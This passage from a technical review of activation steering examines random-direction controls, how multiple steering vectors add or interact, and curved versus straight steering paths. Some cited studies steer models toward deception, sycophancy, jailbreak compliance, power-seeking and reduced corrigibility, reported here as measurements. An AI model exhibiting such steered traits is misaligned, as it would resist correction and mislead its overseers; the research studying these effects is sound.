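The control triples don't show whether the joint push simply moves the activation too far from any normal one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this with 50 random directions at −1000 and eight samples per prompt.

| Steering in Qwen | Length of push | Placeholder text | Flagged by loop detector | Relative diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature, c = −1000 | 1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
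| Three features, c = −500 | 956 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Five control triples, c = −500 | 943–964 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |
| 50 random directions, c = −1000 | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Under random steering, the model often changed the subject of an introspective answer but usually still wrote a recognisable recipe. The upper limit for the placeholder rate under random steering is 0.54%, well below the joint set's lower limit of 4.8%. The gap widens after reading the flagged texts, because all seven joint cases were genuine placeholders, while the six random ones included ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". For recipes alone, which avoids mixing prompts, the counts were 4 of 12 in the joint set and 2 of 400 under random steering. The length of the push cannot explain this difference.

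Five random directions are sometimes enough. The main results in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) hardly varied across its five random vectors. Using more than five helps when the failure being measured is rare. A pilot with five directions found no placeholders in 240 outputs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

However, beating random directions is a fairly weak test, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the chosen direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against 320 random directions, whose cosines with it were typically around 0.01. None had as large an effect as the vector, and their average effect was 26.5% of the vector's. But other directions whose cosine with the vector was only about 0.30 produced 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows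 that direction matters, but not that the chosen direction is the only one that works, or the best.

Pushes of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally either, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each coefficient until the push changed next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched only length and angle. This matters less in Qwen, where the random pushes reduced diversity as much as the philosophy feature did. In the other two models, random pushes reduced it much less than the features did, so matching the disturbance could change the result.

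### Joint effects and longer pushes

Comparing three features with one is harder than comparing them with random directions. At +500, the joint set put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical answers in Qwen, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none of 45. At +1000, where its push is about as long as the joint one, the single feature put them into 25 of 45. With pushes of similar length, the difference is therefore 89% against 56%, rather than 89% against zero. The text was highly repetitive in both of these conditions, so the figures count answers containing philosophical words, not coherent philosophical answers. Llama did write fairly coherent practical answers with its own introspective vocabulary when steered with one feature at +10. The vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of its practical answers, depending on the prompt, and 83.3% of the answers were intact.

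The placeholder result has the same weakness. The philosophy feature at −1000 produced 1 case in 90, and its interval of 0.2% to 6.0% overlaps slightly with the joint set's interval.

In Gemma, the three features are nearly perpendicular, so adding all three with a coefficient of 200 each gives a push of length 345. At that setting, the loop detector flagged 21 of 36 practical answers (58.3%), including a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup", compared with 2 of 120 under random pushes of the same length. With one feature alone, it flagged no answers at +200 and 38.9% at +400. The +400 push is 16% longer than the joint push, and the intervals for their two rates overlap. The features clearly cause more failures than random directions, but the evidence that three features cause more than one at equal length is weak.

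For Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared steering vectors of equal length. The joint set's summed direction has length 1.79, so they tested the joint set at ±10 against one feature and five random directions at ±17.9. The table covers the practical prompts.

| Steering in Llama | Outputs | Flagged by loop detector | Relative diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, c = −10 | 24 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
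| One feature, c = −10 | 30 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature, c = −17.9 | 24 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions, c = −17.9 | 120 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Three features, c = +10 | 24 | 0% | 0.42 |
| One feature, c = +17.9 | 24 | 0% | 0.79 |
| Random directions, c = +17.9 | 120 | 2.5% | 0.94 |

At negative coefficients, lengthening the single push was enough to reproduce the loss of diversity. The failure rates of 20.8% and 12.5% are only five and three outputs, and detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 310 outputs per cell. At positive coefficients, the joint set reduced diversity much more than a single push of the same length, although the loop detector flagged neither. This is the best evidence in Llama that the combination itself has an effect, but it comes from three prompts.

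## When the effects of several directions add up and when they interact

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, Qwen's recipes lost their content, although suppressing any one of them equally hard left the recipes usable. To decide whether such a result is surprising, an experimenter needs a prediction from the separate effects. The toy map supplies the simplest one: each vector shifts the log-odds of behaviour B by the same amount whatever the other coefficient is. Adding a product term breaks that rule:

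L = −4 + 2c1 + c2 + c1c2.

Along each axis one of the coefficients is zero, so the product vanishes and a sweep of either vector alone gives the same results as before. At (1, 1), however, L rises from −1 to 0 and the probability of B from 0.27 to 0.50. The border still meets the axes at (2, 0) and (0, 4), but between them it now follows

c2 = (4 − 2c1) / (1 + c1),

a curve that bends towards the unsteered corner. If the product term were −c1c2 instead, the two sweeps would again look the same, but the probability of B at (2, 1) would be 0.27 rather than 0.73.

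Two one-dimensional sweeps therefore cannot predict a two-dimensional map. They fix the cells along two edges and leave the rest open. To find the product term, the experimenter has to run at least one joint cell and calculate the interaction:

L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) − L(0, 1) + L(0, 0).

This is 0 in the original toy map and 0 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 in the new one. Because the calculation combines four estimates, its standard error is twice that of a single cell if all four are equally noisy. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of vectors, and sixteen vectors have 120 pairs and 560 triples.

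### Switching features on and off

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions among features that were already active in a model. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at one layer and token. They kept a random subset of these features and subtracted the others' contributions from the activation, leaving the rest of it, including the SAE's reconstruction error, unchanged. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, in most tasks the difference between two logits, such as those for the right and wrong forms of a verb.

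This is a grid with 16 axes and two settings on each, which makes 65,536 cells. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them per prompt, fitted their models to 256 and tested the predictions on the other 128. If s is 1 for a feature they kept and 0 for one they removed, the first-order model of the response is

g ≈ a + b1 s1 + b2 s2 + ... + b16 s16.

The pairwise model adds a term for every pair of switches, such as b12 s1 s2, which corresponds to c1c2 in the toy map. Higher-order terms multiply three or more switches.

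Ma and colleagues' measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the share of the variance in the response across subsets of features that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. A first-order SAR of 0.05 means that the features' separate effects explain 95% of the variance. They prove that if each feature has an independent 50% chance of staying in the subset, the first-order SAR equals the share of variance that comes from interactions.

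An interaction can matter even when the SAR is low. With the two toy vectors as switches, the four values of L are −4, −2, −3 and 0. Their variance is 2.19, and the product term accounts for only 0.06 of it, so the first-order SAR is 0.029. Yet the same term raised the probability of B from 0.27 to 0.50. The best first-order model is fitted to all four cells, so it absorbs part of the interaction into the separate effects and misses each cell by 0.25. Adding up effects measured one at a time misses the joint cell by 1. SAR thus measures how well a sum can describe combinations after being fitted to some of them, which is easier than predicting combinations from the effects of each direction alone.

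Across three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six tasks, the median first-order SAR ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Ma and colleagues also calculated rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the test subsets. It averaged 0.978 for the first-order model and 0.996 for the pairwise model, which did better in all 18 combinations of language model and task. Adding 120 random three-way terms helped less than adding the 120 pairwise ones in every combination, so the extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement.

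Interactions were usually larger in early layers. When Mistral had to copy a name, the first-order SAR was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. A change at layer 8 passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Smaller changes were also more additive. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the SAR in eight of the nine settings tested, as expected for any smooth response. In the toy map, halving both coefficients halves the separate effects but divides the product term by four.

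### The same subspace in other coordinates

Ma and colleagues tested whether additivity is specific to the SAE features or holds for any choice of axes in the subspace that the 16 contributions span. They used random rotations to rewrite the contributions as 16 other vectors with the same span and sum, then switched those on and off. The SAE features had a lower median SAR in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the rotated vectors. When Mistral had to compare numbers, the two medians were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

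The choice of axes therefore affects how additive a model looks, so a good additive fit doesn't show that SAE features act independently. If only one of the 16 features matters and the response to it is strongly curved, switching that feature on and off still produces just two values, which a first-order model can fit perfectly. After a rotation, many switches each change the amount of that feature, so the amount takes many values and the curvature appears as interactions. Some subsets of rotated vectors also contain a negative amount of a feature, or more of it than the original activation did, which never happens when the features themselves are switched.

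### Interference from length and angle

Ghasemi and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with summed steering vectors to geometry. The vectors differ in length, and some partly oppose or repeat each other. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If all four vectors have length 1, adding the expert vector cancels 45% of the push towards conciseness, while adding the empathetic vector strengthens the push towards a casual tone by 46%. Unequal lengths can make the cancellation worse. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, the sum would push the activation slightly away from conciseness, since 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26.

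The expert vector can reduce conciseness without any product term. An experimenter who swept that vector alone would see the loss if they scored conciseness as well as expertise, and the joint effect of steering along several directions could still equal the sum of the separate effects. Product terms come instead from the nonlinear layers after the steered one.

The angle between steering vectors seems to matter in practice. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors works when they are roughly perpendicular, as with output language and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). It also reports that adding them becomes less reliable as their cosine similarity rises, as with language and conciseness in later layers. The choice of layer matters too. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and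 Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier work in which several vectors applied at one layer interfered destructively, and other work that had more success applying them at separate layers.

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a rotation. Where Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a single plane, Ghasemi and colleagues build a plane for each attribute and merge the planes into one subspace with perpendicular axes. The procedure at each token is to:

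1. measure the activation's component along each attribute's direction;
2. skip any attribute whose component is already positive, and weight each of the others by the size of its negative component;
3. add the weighted directions together to get one target direction;
4. turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to the target, keeping its length and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

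Suppose two attribute directions are perpendicular, and the activation has components of −3 and −4 along them and no other component in the subspace. The rotation changes these components to 3 and 4. An optional "boost" then adds some of each attribute's vector, using the same weights. ORBIT has no separate coefficient for each attribute, so it steers toward a joint target and doesn't produce a grid of strengths.

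Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on five conversational tones and on five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 10 on each attribute being steered. For the summed vectors, they used the largest strength that kept the text coherent. The table gives ORBIT's average rating minus that of the summed vectors.

| Model and attributes | One attribute | Two | Three |
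|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 0.15 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 0.59 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.62 |

ORBIT scored higher in 16 of the 18 settings. Interference can't explain its lead in the first column, where there is only one attribute. That lead may come from steering at every layer, whereas the summed vectors act at one. If ORBIT also reduces interference, its lead should grow as attributes are added. For traits in the two larger models, the lead more than doubles between one attribute and three. For tones it doesn't grow this way, even though the strongly opposed and overlapping pairs above are tones. The trait vectors differ more in length, so unequal lengths may be a bigger problem than opposed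 or overlapping directions.

Much of the effect in Qwen also comes from the boost, which is a selective form of addition. For pairs of traits, the average rating was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost at its standard size, while coherence fell from 86 to 82. Both methods failed on some combinations. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards three tones at once, the tone that did worst ended up about one point below its unsteered rating with either method.

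*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a different remedy, training each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Omitting this step significantly reduced how often several traits succeeded together. Training this way could help with product terms as well as angles, because the new vector can adapt to how the model behaves under the earlier ones.

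The best direction for two traits at once may also lie outside the plane of the two single directions. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models play fictional characters and scored the characters on eight personality tendencies. For a pair of tendencies, they made a joint direction from the difference in activations between the ten characters with the highest combined score and the ten with the lowest. They then fitted a weighted sum of the two single directions to it. For a joint direction of length 1, the part left over had an average length of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma, about half as much as for unrelated pairs.

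A remainder of 0.38 means the joint direction lies 22° from the plane of the two single directions, so a map drawn on that plane would come close to the joint direction but not include it. With only ten characters in each group, some of that remainder is probably noise. Zai and colleagues did not test whether steering with the fitted sum changes behaviour in the same way as steering with the joint direction.

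### Eight vectors in a smaller subspace

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, combined up to eight vectors for harmful ways of responding to people in distress, to study such conversations and develop protective prompts. Each vector acts at its own layer, and all share one strength. Even a single vector could make the text incoherent at a strength of 2, so they trimmed the vectors before combining them. At each steered layer, they recorded the activations for 500 varied prompts, found the directions along which the activations varied most, and kept only the part of the steering vector that lies within those directions. The number of directions kept is the rank.

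They tested seven ranks, from 4 to 256, and untrimmed vectors, each at five strengths from 0 to 2.5. The paper reports 43 configurations, but its results for Llama-3.1-8B list 41, including a separate unsteered baseline. Each cell below shows average trait score / coherence, both out of 100. The baseline is 15 / 90.

| Rank | Strength 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 / 89 | 18 / 86 | 27 / 73 | 33 / 55 |
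| 64 | 19 / 89 | 30 / 82 | 43 / 60 | 44 / 40 |
| 128 | 26 / 86 | 44 / 69 | 47 / 46 | 42 / 26 |
| 256 | 31 / 84 | 49 / 58 | 47 / 31 | 37 / 15 |
| Untrimmed | 43 / 5 | 15 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 6 / 0 |

Chia and colleagues looked for settings that no other setting beats on both trait score and coherence, and chose two of them for their later experiments. Rank 256 at strength 1.0 raises the trait score by 16 points and lowers coherence by 7. Rank 128 at strength 1.5 raises the trait score by 28 points and lowers coherence by 21.

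Raising the rank and raising the strength have partly the same effect, because trimming shortens a vector and a higher rank leaves more of it. But they are not interchangeable. Rank 16 at strength 2.5 and rank 256 at strength 1.0 give similar trait scores, 33 and 31, but coherence is 55 at the first setting and 84 at the second. Keeping more of each vector and using a lower strength worked better there. With untrimmed vectors, the text had already broken down at strength 1.0, but Chia and colleagues tried no strength between 0 and 1.0. At a lower strength, untrimmed vectors might have done as well as the trimmed ones.

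The eight runs at strength 0 apply no steering, so rank can't affect them. They all scored between 10.6 and 11.4 for the traits, about four points below the baseline the paper uses to calculate its gains, so a gain of a few points means little. The grid also can't show whether the eight vectors interact, because they always change together and there is no row for a single trimmed vector to compare them with.

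### Which readouts are additive

The choice of readout can create interactions by itself. In the original toy map, where the log-odds are perfectly additive, the same calculation on probabilities gives 0.27 − 0.12 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12 for the four cells nearest the unsteered corner and −0.12 for the four cells at the opposite corner. The two vectors seem to strengthen each other's effects on one side of the border and weaken them on the other, although neither changes the other's effect on the log-odds.

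Ma and colleagues obtained their low SARs from logits, which avoid this problem. In a steering test where they measured accuracy instead, the effects were much less additive. They took 16 SAE features that earlier work had selected for steering Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and added each at its own layer with a fixed coefficient. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for 1,024 on-off combinations, half for fitting and half for testing. The first-order model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. Rank fidelity was 0.587 for the first-order model and 0.779 for the pairwise model.

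Adding pairwise terms raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, with smaller drops in maths, economics and engineering. Each subject had only 100 questions, and a model with 137 coefficients can easily fit noise in so little data. The first-order model did worse with more features. In a smaller sample of combinations, it left 26% of the variance unexplained with six features and 78% with 16.

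Accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit, so effects that add up exactly in the logits can still interact in the accuracy. The steering test also added vectors at 16 layers instead of removing contributions at one, which could have produced real interactions. Scoring the same runs by the logit of the correct answer, relative to the others, would help separate the two causes.

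A judge's ratings are even further removed from the logits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 trait vectors and compared each trait's rating in the pair with its rating when steered alone. In 64 pairs, both traits kept a rating of at least 50 and lost no more than 20 points. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both lost more than 20 points. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the unsteered model expressed neither trait strongly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that traits a model shows by default act as an anchor.

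They tested whether each trait survives, which is a looser requirement than additivity. A trait rated near 100 on its own cannot show a further gain. They also used both vectors at the maximum strength and did not include a control that paired a trait vector with a random one of equal length. Some of the 40 failures may therefore be ordinary oversteering, where adding any second vector of that length would have spoiled the text.

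The evidence that effects add up is strongest for differences between logits, when the changes are small and few layers remain between the steering and the output. Bigelow and colleagues also expect the effects of context and steering to add up on the scale of logit differences. For accuracy and judges' ratings, varying the strength of each direction separately is a poor substitute for testing combinations of strengths.

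## Straight and curved paths across a two-dimensional concept

Adding two steering vectors in different amounts always gives points on a flat plane. The activations that a model normally computes for a concept may lie on a curved surface instead, so a flat map can include many cells whose activations ordinary text never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along such a surface. Steering in a straight line often made the outputs jump from one value of the concept to a distant one, which would look like a border on a steering map.

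### A curve through the days of the week

A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface inside activation space. Although each point on it is an activation with thousands of numbers, one or two coordinates are enough to say where on the manifold it lies. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They then:

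1. reduced the activations to their 64 leading principal components;
2. averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point per day;
3. drew a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, exactly through the seven points.

The result is a function s(u) that turns a position u on the curve into an activation. To steer from position u0 to position u1, t runs from 0 to 1 in one of these formulas:

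straight: (1 − t) s(u0) + t s(u1)

curved: s((1 − t) u0 + t u1).

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. On a curve, where s(u) is the point at position u, moving by α means adding s(u + α) − s(u), which depends on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this kind of vector in text-to-image models and shows that adding a fixed vector is a special case. If the curve is a straight line, s(u) = c + uw, the added vector is αw everywhere.

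### From Monday to Friday by two routes

Suppose the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday would be 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from the nearest days, Saturday and Sunday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Wednesday. The midpoint would therefore resemble no particular day, whereas every point on the circle would be within 0.45 of one.

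Llama's curve is only roughly circular, but the outputs behave much as this picture suggests. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the Monday-to-Friday case. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. The straight path gave noisy outputs, including tokens that were not days. Across their tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues saw probability jump between values that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

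They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages, using 50 points per path and 16 prompts. To score a path, they also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. The distance between a steered output p and the closest point q on that curve is

−ln(√(p1 q1) + √(p2 q2) + ...),

which is zero if the two are identical. The first column of figures in the table adds up this distance over the 50 points. The second gives the correlation between distances in activation space, measured along the curve or straight across, and distances along the output curve.

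| Task | Total departure from normal outputs, curved / straight | Correlation with output distances, curved / straight | Fit to the activation curve, optimised / straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

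The last column comes from a test in the opposite direction. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth path through the outputs and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the activation curve, but the paths it found bent towards that curve. The column gives the fit as an R², where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve. The R² for ages was below one half.

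Steering along the curve reduced the total departure by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays, though, even the straight path's total of 0.93 averages only 0.019 per point, an overlap of about 98% with a normal output. This would fit a path whose outputs are odd only for a short stretch near the middle. The score also can't detect jumps. If the output switched from a normal Monday distribution to a normal Friday one in a single step, every point would lie on the output curve and the total would be zero. The evidence for jumps comes from the plotted paths. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure, the share of in-between values that become the model's top prediction somewhere along the path. With a fitted spline, this share ranged from 37% for weekdays to 95% for ages.

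The comparison has a more serious flaw. On the straight path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the point on the line. On the curved path, they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the damage on the straight path could therefore come from losing the part of the activation outside those components.

When Oozeer and colleagues ran the same four tasks and replaced only the 64 components on both paths, the curve's advantage nearly disappeared. The straight and curved paths scored 0.101 and 0.101 for weekdays, 0.112 and 0.115 for months, 0.026 and 0.023 for letters, and 0.188 and 0.208 for ages. But their weekday steering hardly worked on either path. The top prediction was a day at only 4% to 5% of the points, and the paths ended on the right day for 29% of the pairs. The letters comparison is more informative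 because about 80% of the points on both paths gave a letter, and the curve scored 11% lower. These results make the factor of 2.8 an unreliable estimate of how much the path's shape contributes, though they don't refute the original results.

### Moving along one side of a grid

Weekdays need only one coordinate, so to study a concept with two, Wurgaft and colleagues used a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. They assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words on the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before and the walk never returned straight to the previous square. The model never saw the grid, so to predict the next word it had to work out from the walk which words were neighbours. Its predictions show which square it is tracking, because they favour the words on neighbouring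 squares.

The experimenters averaged the last-token activations for each square and fitted a thin-plate spline, the least bent surface that passes through all 25 averages. The spline s(x, y) gives an activation for any column x and row y, including locations between squares. The curved path from the left edge to the right edge along the third row is s(1 + 4t, 3), with t going from 0 to 1. The straight path is a weighted average of the activations at the two ends, with the weight shifting from the left end to the right.

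When steering followed the curved surface along a row, the model's predictions moved smoothly through the squares in between, and the row stayed almost the same. Steering along a column worked the same way. On the straight path, the predictions jumped between the end locations. The surface is roughly a dome, because a random walk visits the inner squares more often than those at the edge. The predictions may have jumped because a straight line between opposite edges runs underneath the dome and misses the activations for the middle squares.

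Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern with 81 words arranged on a 9 × 9 cylinder, where one coordinate wraps around. The correlations there were 0.99 for distances along the surface and 0.81 for straight-line distances.

The smooth movement is partly a consequence of the method. The surface passes through the average activation for every square, and with only four layers left, each average should produce predictions that suit its square. The test is more demanding between squares, where the spline interpolates. The experimenters also supplied the true grid coordinates when they fitted the surface, so the two axes did not come from the model alone. They show the independence of row and column in plots of paths averaged over five prompts,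 which makes it hard to judge how much changing one coordinate shifts the other.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number probabilities matched the distribution, so they had a measurable mean and standard deviation. The researchers then steered activations to move the mean from 300 to 700, aiming to keep the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line had made the standard deviation much larger by the time the mean reached 500, whereas steering along a fitted curve kept it close to 100. On a flat map of the two quantities, moving along the mean axis would therefore change both.

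Sarfati and colleagues found that the surface for the mean and spread together is not a simple sum of one curve for each, so adding two such curves would not solve this problem.

However, a wide spread can also come from a natural activation. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the unsteered model adjusted its mean quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Outputs along the straight path no longer had a standard deviation of 100, but the path may have passed near activations that the model produces when it is unsure.

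### A car between two positions

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a visual world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from the current frame and an action. They trained it on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took the encoder's activations from 100 runs, ordered them by the car's position, and fitted a curve through them.

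They then steered from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 steps and decoded the activations into images. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering along the straight path made the car blurred or put it in an ambiguous place before it jumped to its destination. Because images are easy to inspect, the straight path gives a clear example of a state that the network would not normally produce.

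Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in the network's "output" probabilities over positions, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These figures are less independent than those for the language model. The experimenters calculated the probabilities from how close an activation was to the average activation for each position, which built in some agreement. The correlation for straight-line distances is low because the curve folds back on itself, so the wall at one end and the goal near the other have neighbouring activations even though the positions are far apart.

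### Separating a bad path from a real border

A flat steering map with Monday at one corner and Friday at another might show two wide areas with a sharp border between them and no sign of Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Crossing the border would change the output, but that would not mean that the model represents Monday and Friday as neighbours or has a switch between them, because the missing days lie outside the plane of the map.

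An experimenter can check by steering between the same two end points along both paths. If the jump disappears on the curve, the straight path was responsible. If the output also changes abruptly on the curve, the border more probably belongs to the concept or to the later layers, as it would if the path crossed between two basins. The comparison needs several precautions:

- Both methods must replace the same part of the activation, which Wurgaft and colleagues' did not.
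- Both paths must reach the target. If neither does, as in most of Oozeer and colleagues' weekday runs, the result says nothing about borders.
- The rate of change should be per unit of distance, not per step. On the ideal weekday circle, the route from Monday through Wednesday to Friday is 3.59 long and the straight line 1.95, so equal numbers of steps would make the curved route look smoother.

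A third path would help show why the curve works. It would go in short straight segments from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's, and so on. If it did as well as the spline, the curve's advantage would come from staying near normal activations rather than from its exact shape between the daily averages.

To check a whole map, the experimenter can draw a second heat map over the same cells, showing how far each steered activation lies from its nearest unsteered neighbours. A border that coincides with a rise in this distance is suspect. But the unsteered set has to be broad. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days, its answers became less certain as the number grew, and the average activations formed additional circles that together resembled a cylinder. If the reference set contained only easy questions, the experimenter would wrongly treat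 the activations for hard ones as abnormal.

A fitted surface also makes it possible to redraw the map with the surface's coordinates as axes. Each cell (x, y) then receives the activation s(x, y) instead of a sum of two vectors. A border that appears in both maps is much better evidence of a transition in the concept than one that appears only in the original map.

### Curveball steering

None of these tasks involves the behaviours people usually want to steer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a different curved method to traits such as power-seeking and humour. The method uses kernel principal component analysis, which adds products of an activation's coordinates, such as squares, to the original coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. A straight line in this enlarged space can correspond to a curve in activation space.

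Write φ for the mapping into the leading components of that space and φ⁻¹ for an approximate mapping back. The steered activation is

h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + r,

where z is the difference of means between the two classes in the new space, scaled to length 1, and r = h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)) restores what the mapping loses. If the mapping uses no products, the method reduces to steering along a fixed direction.

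Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature and the steering strength. Curveball and straight steering performed similarly at low curvature, but at high curvature straight steering left the surface while Curveball mostly stayed near it. Curveball came about as close to the target class as straight steering, or closer, in 72.9% of the combinations tested.

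They then steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows give the increase in a judge's rating out of 100.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
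| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1. In Llama, each method did better four times, so the abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong. Straight steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but strongly affected its written ones, which may mean that the strengths tried on the multiple-choice questions were too small. The figures don't show how much each method reduced coherence.

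To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues looked for evidence that the best direction varies across the activation space. They clustered Llama's activations for non-corrigible answers and calculated a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from each other and from the overall vector. When they moved each activation a small step in the Curveball space, the directions of the resulting pushes also fell into several groups. These results agree with the cylindrical hypothesis of Gao and colleagues, in which the same push helps on one prompt and hinders on another.

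The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because grouping activations by position also groups them by chance variation. The differences from their paired activations would therefore vary between clusters even if the true direction were the same everywhere. Repeating the analysis on artificial data with one fixed direction would show how much variation to expect. Corrigibility in Llama is also one of the five cases where straight steering worked better than curved steering, so any variation in direction did not give the curved method an advantage there.

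Their measurement of curvature has a similar weakness. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treat a ratio far from 1 as a sign of curvature, but an autoencoder that doubled all lengths when decompressing would give a ratio of 2 even on flat data.

### Where a straight line is enough

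Straight steering needs two groups of examples and one addition per token, and Aparin and Gaintseva describe it as simple and effective in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues' method needs an average activation for every value of the concept and a known arrangement of those values. Both are easy to get for weekdays, but nobody has established whether sycophancy or refusal has a corresponding surface, or what it would look like. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, while the older datasets others had used for steering had 200 to 300 examples. Their method must also map activations into the curved space and back for every token, and they tested it only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

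Goodfire accepts that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line. It should also work over short distances, because a small part of any smooth curve is nearly straight. On the ideal weekday circle, a line between neighbouring days is never further from the circle than 10% of the radius, compared with 78% for the line from Monday to Friday. False borders are therefore less likely near the centre of a flat steering map, where both coefficients are small, than near its edges.

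## A map of context length against steering strength

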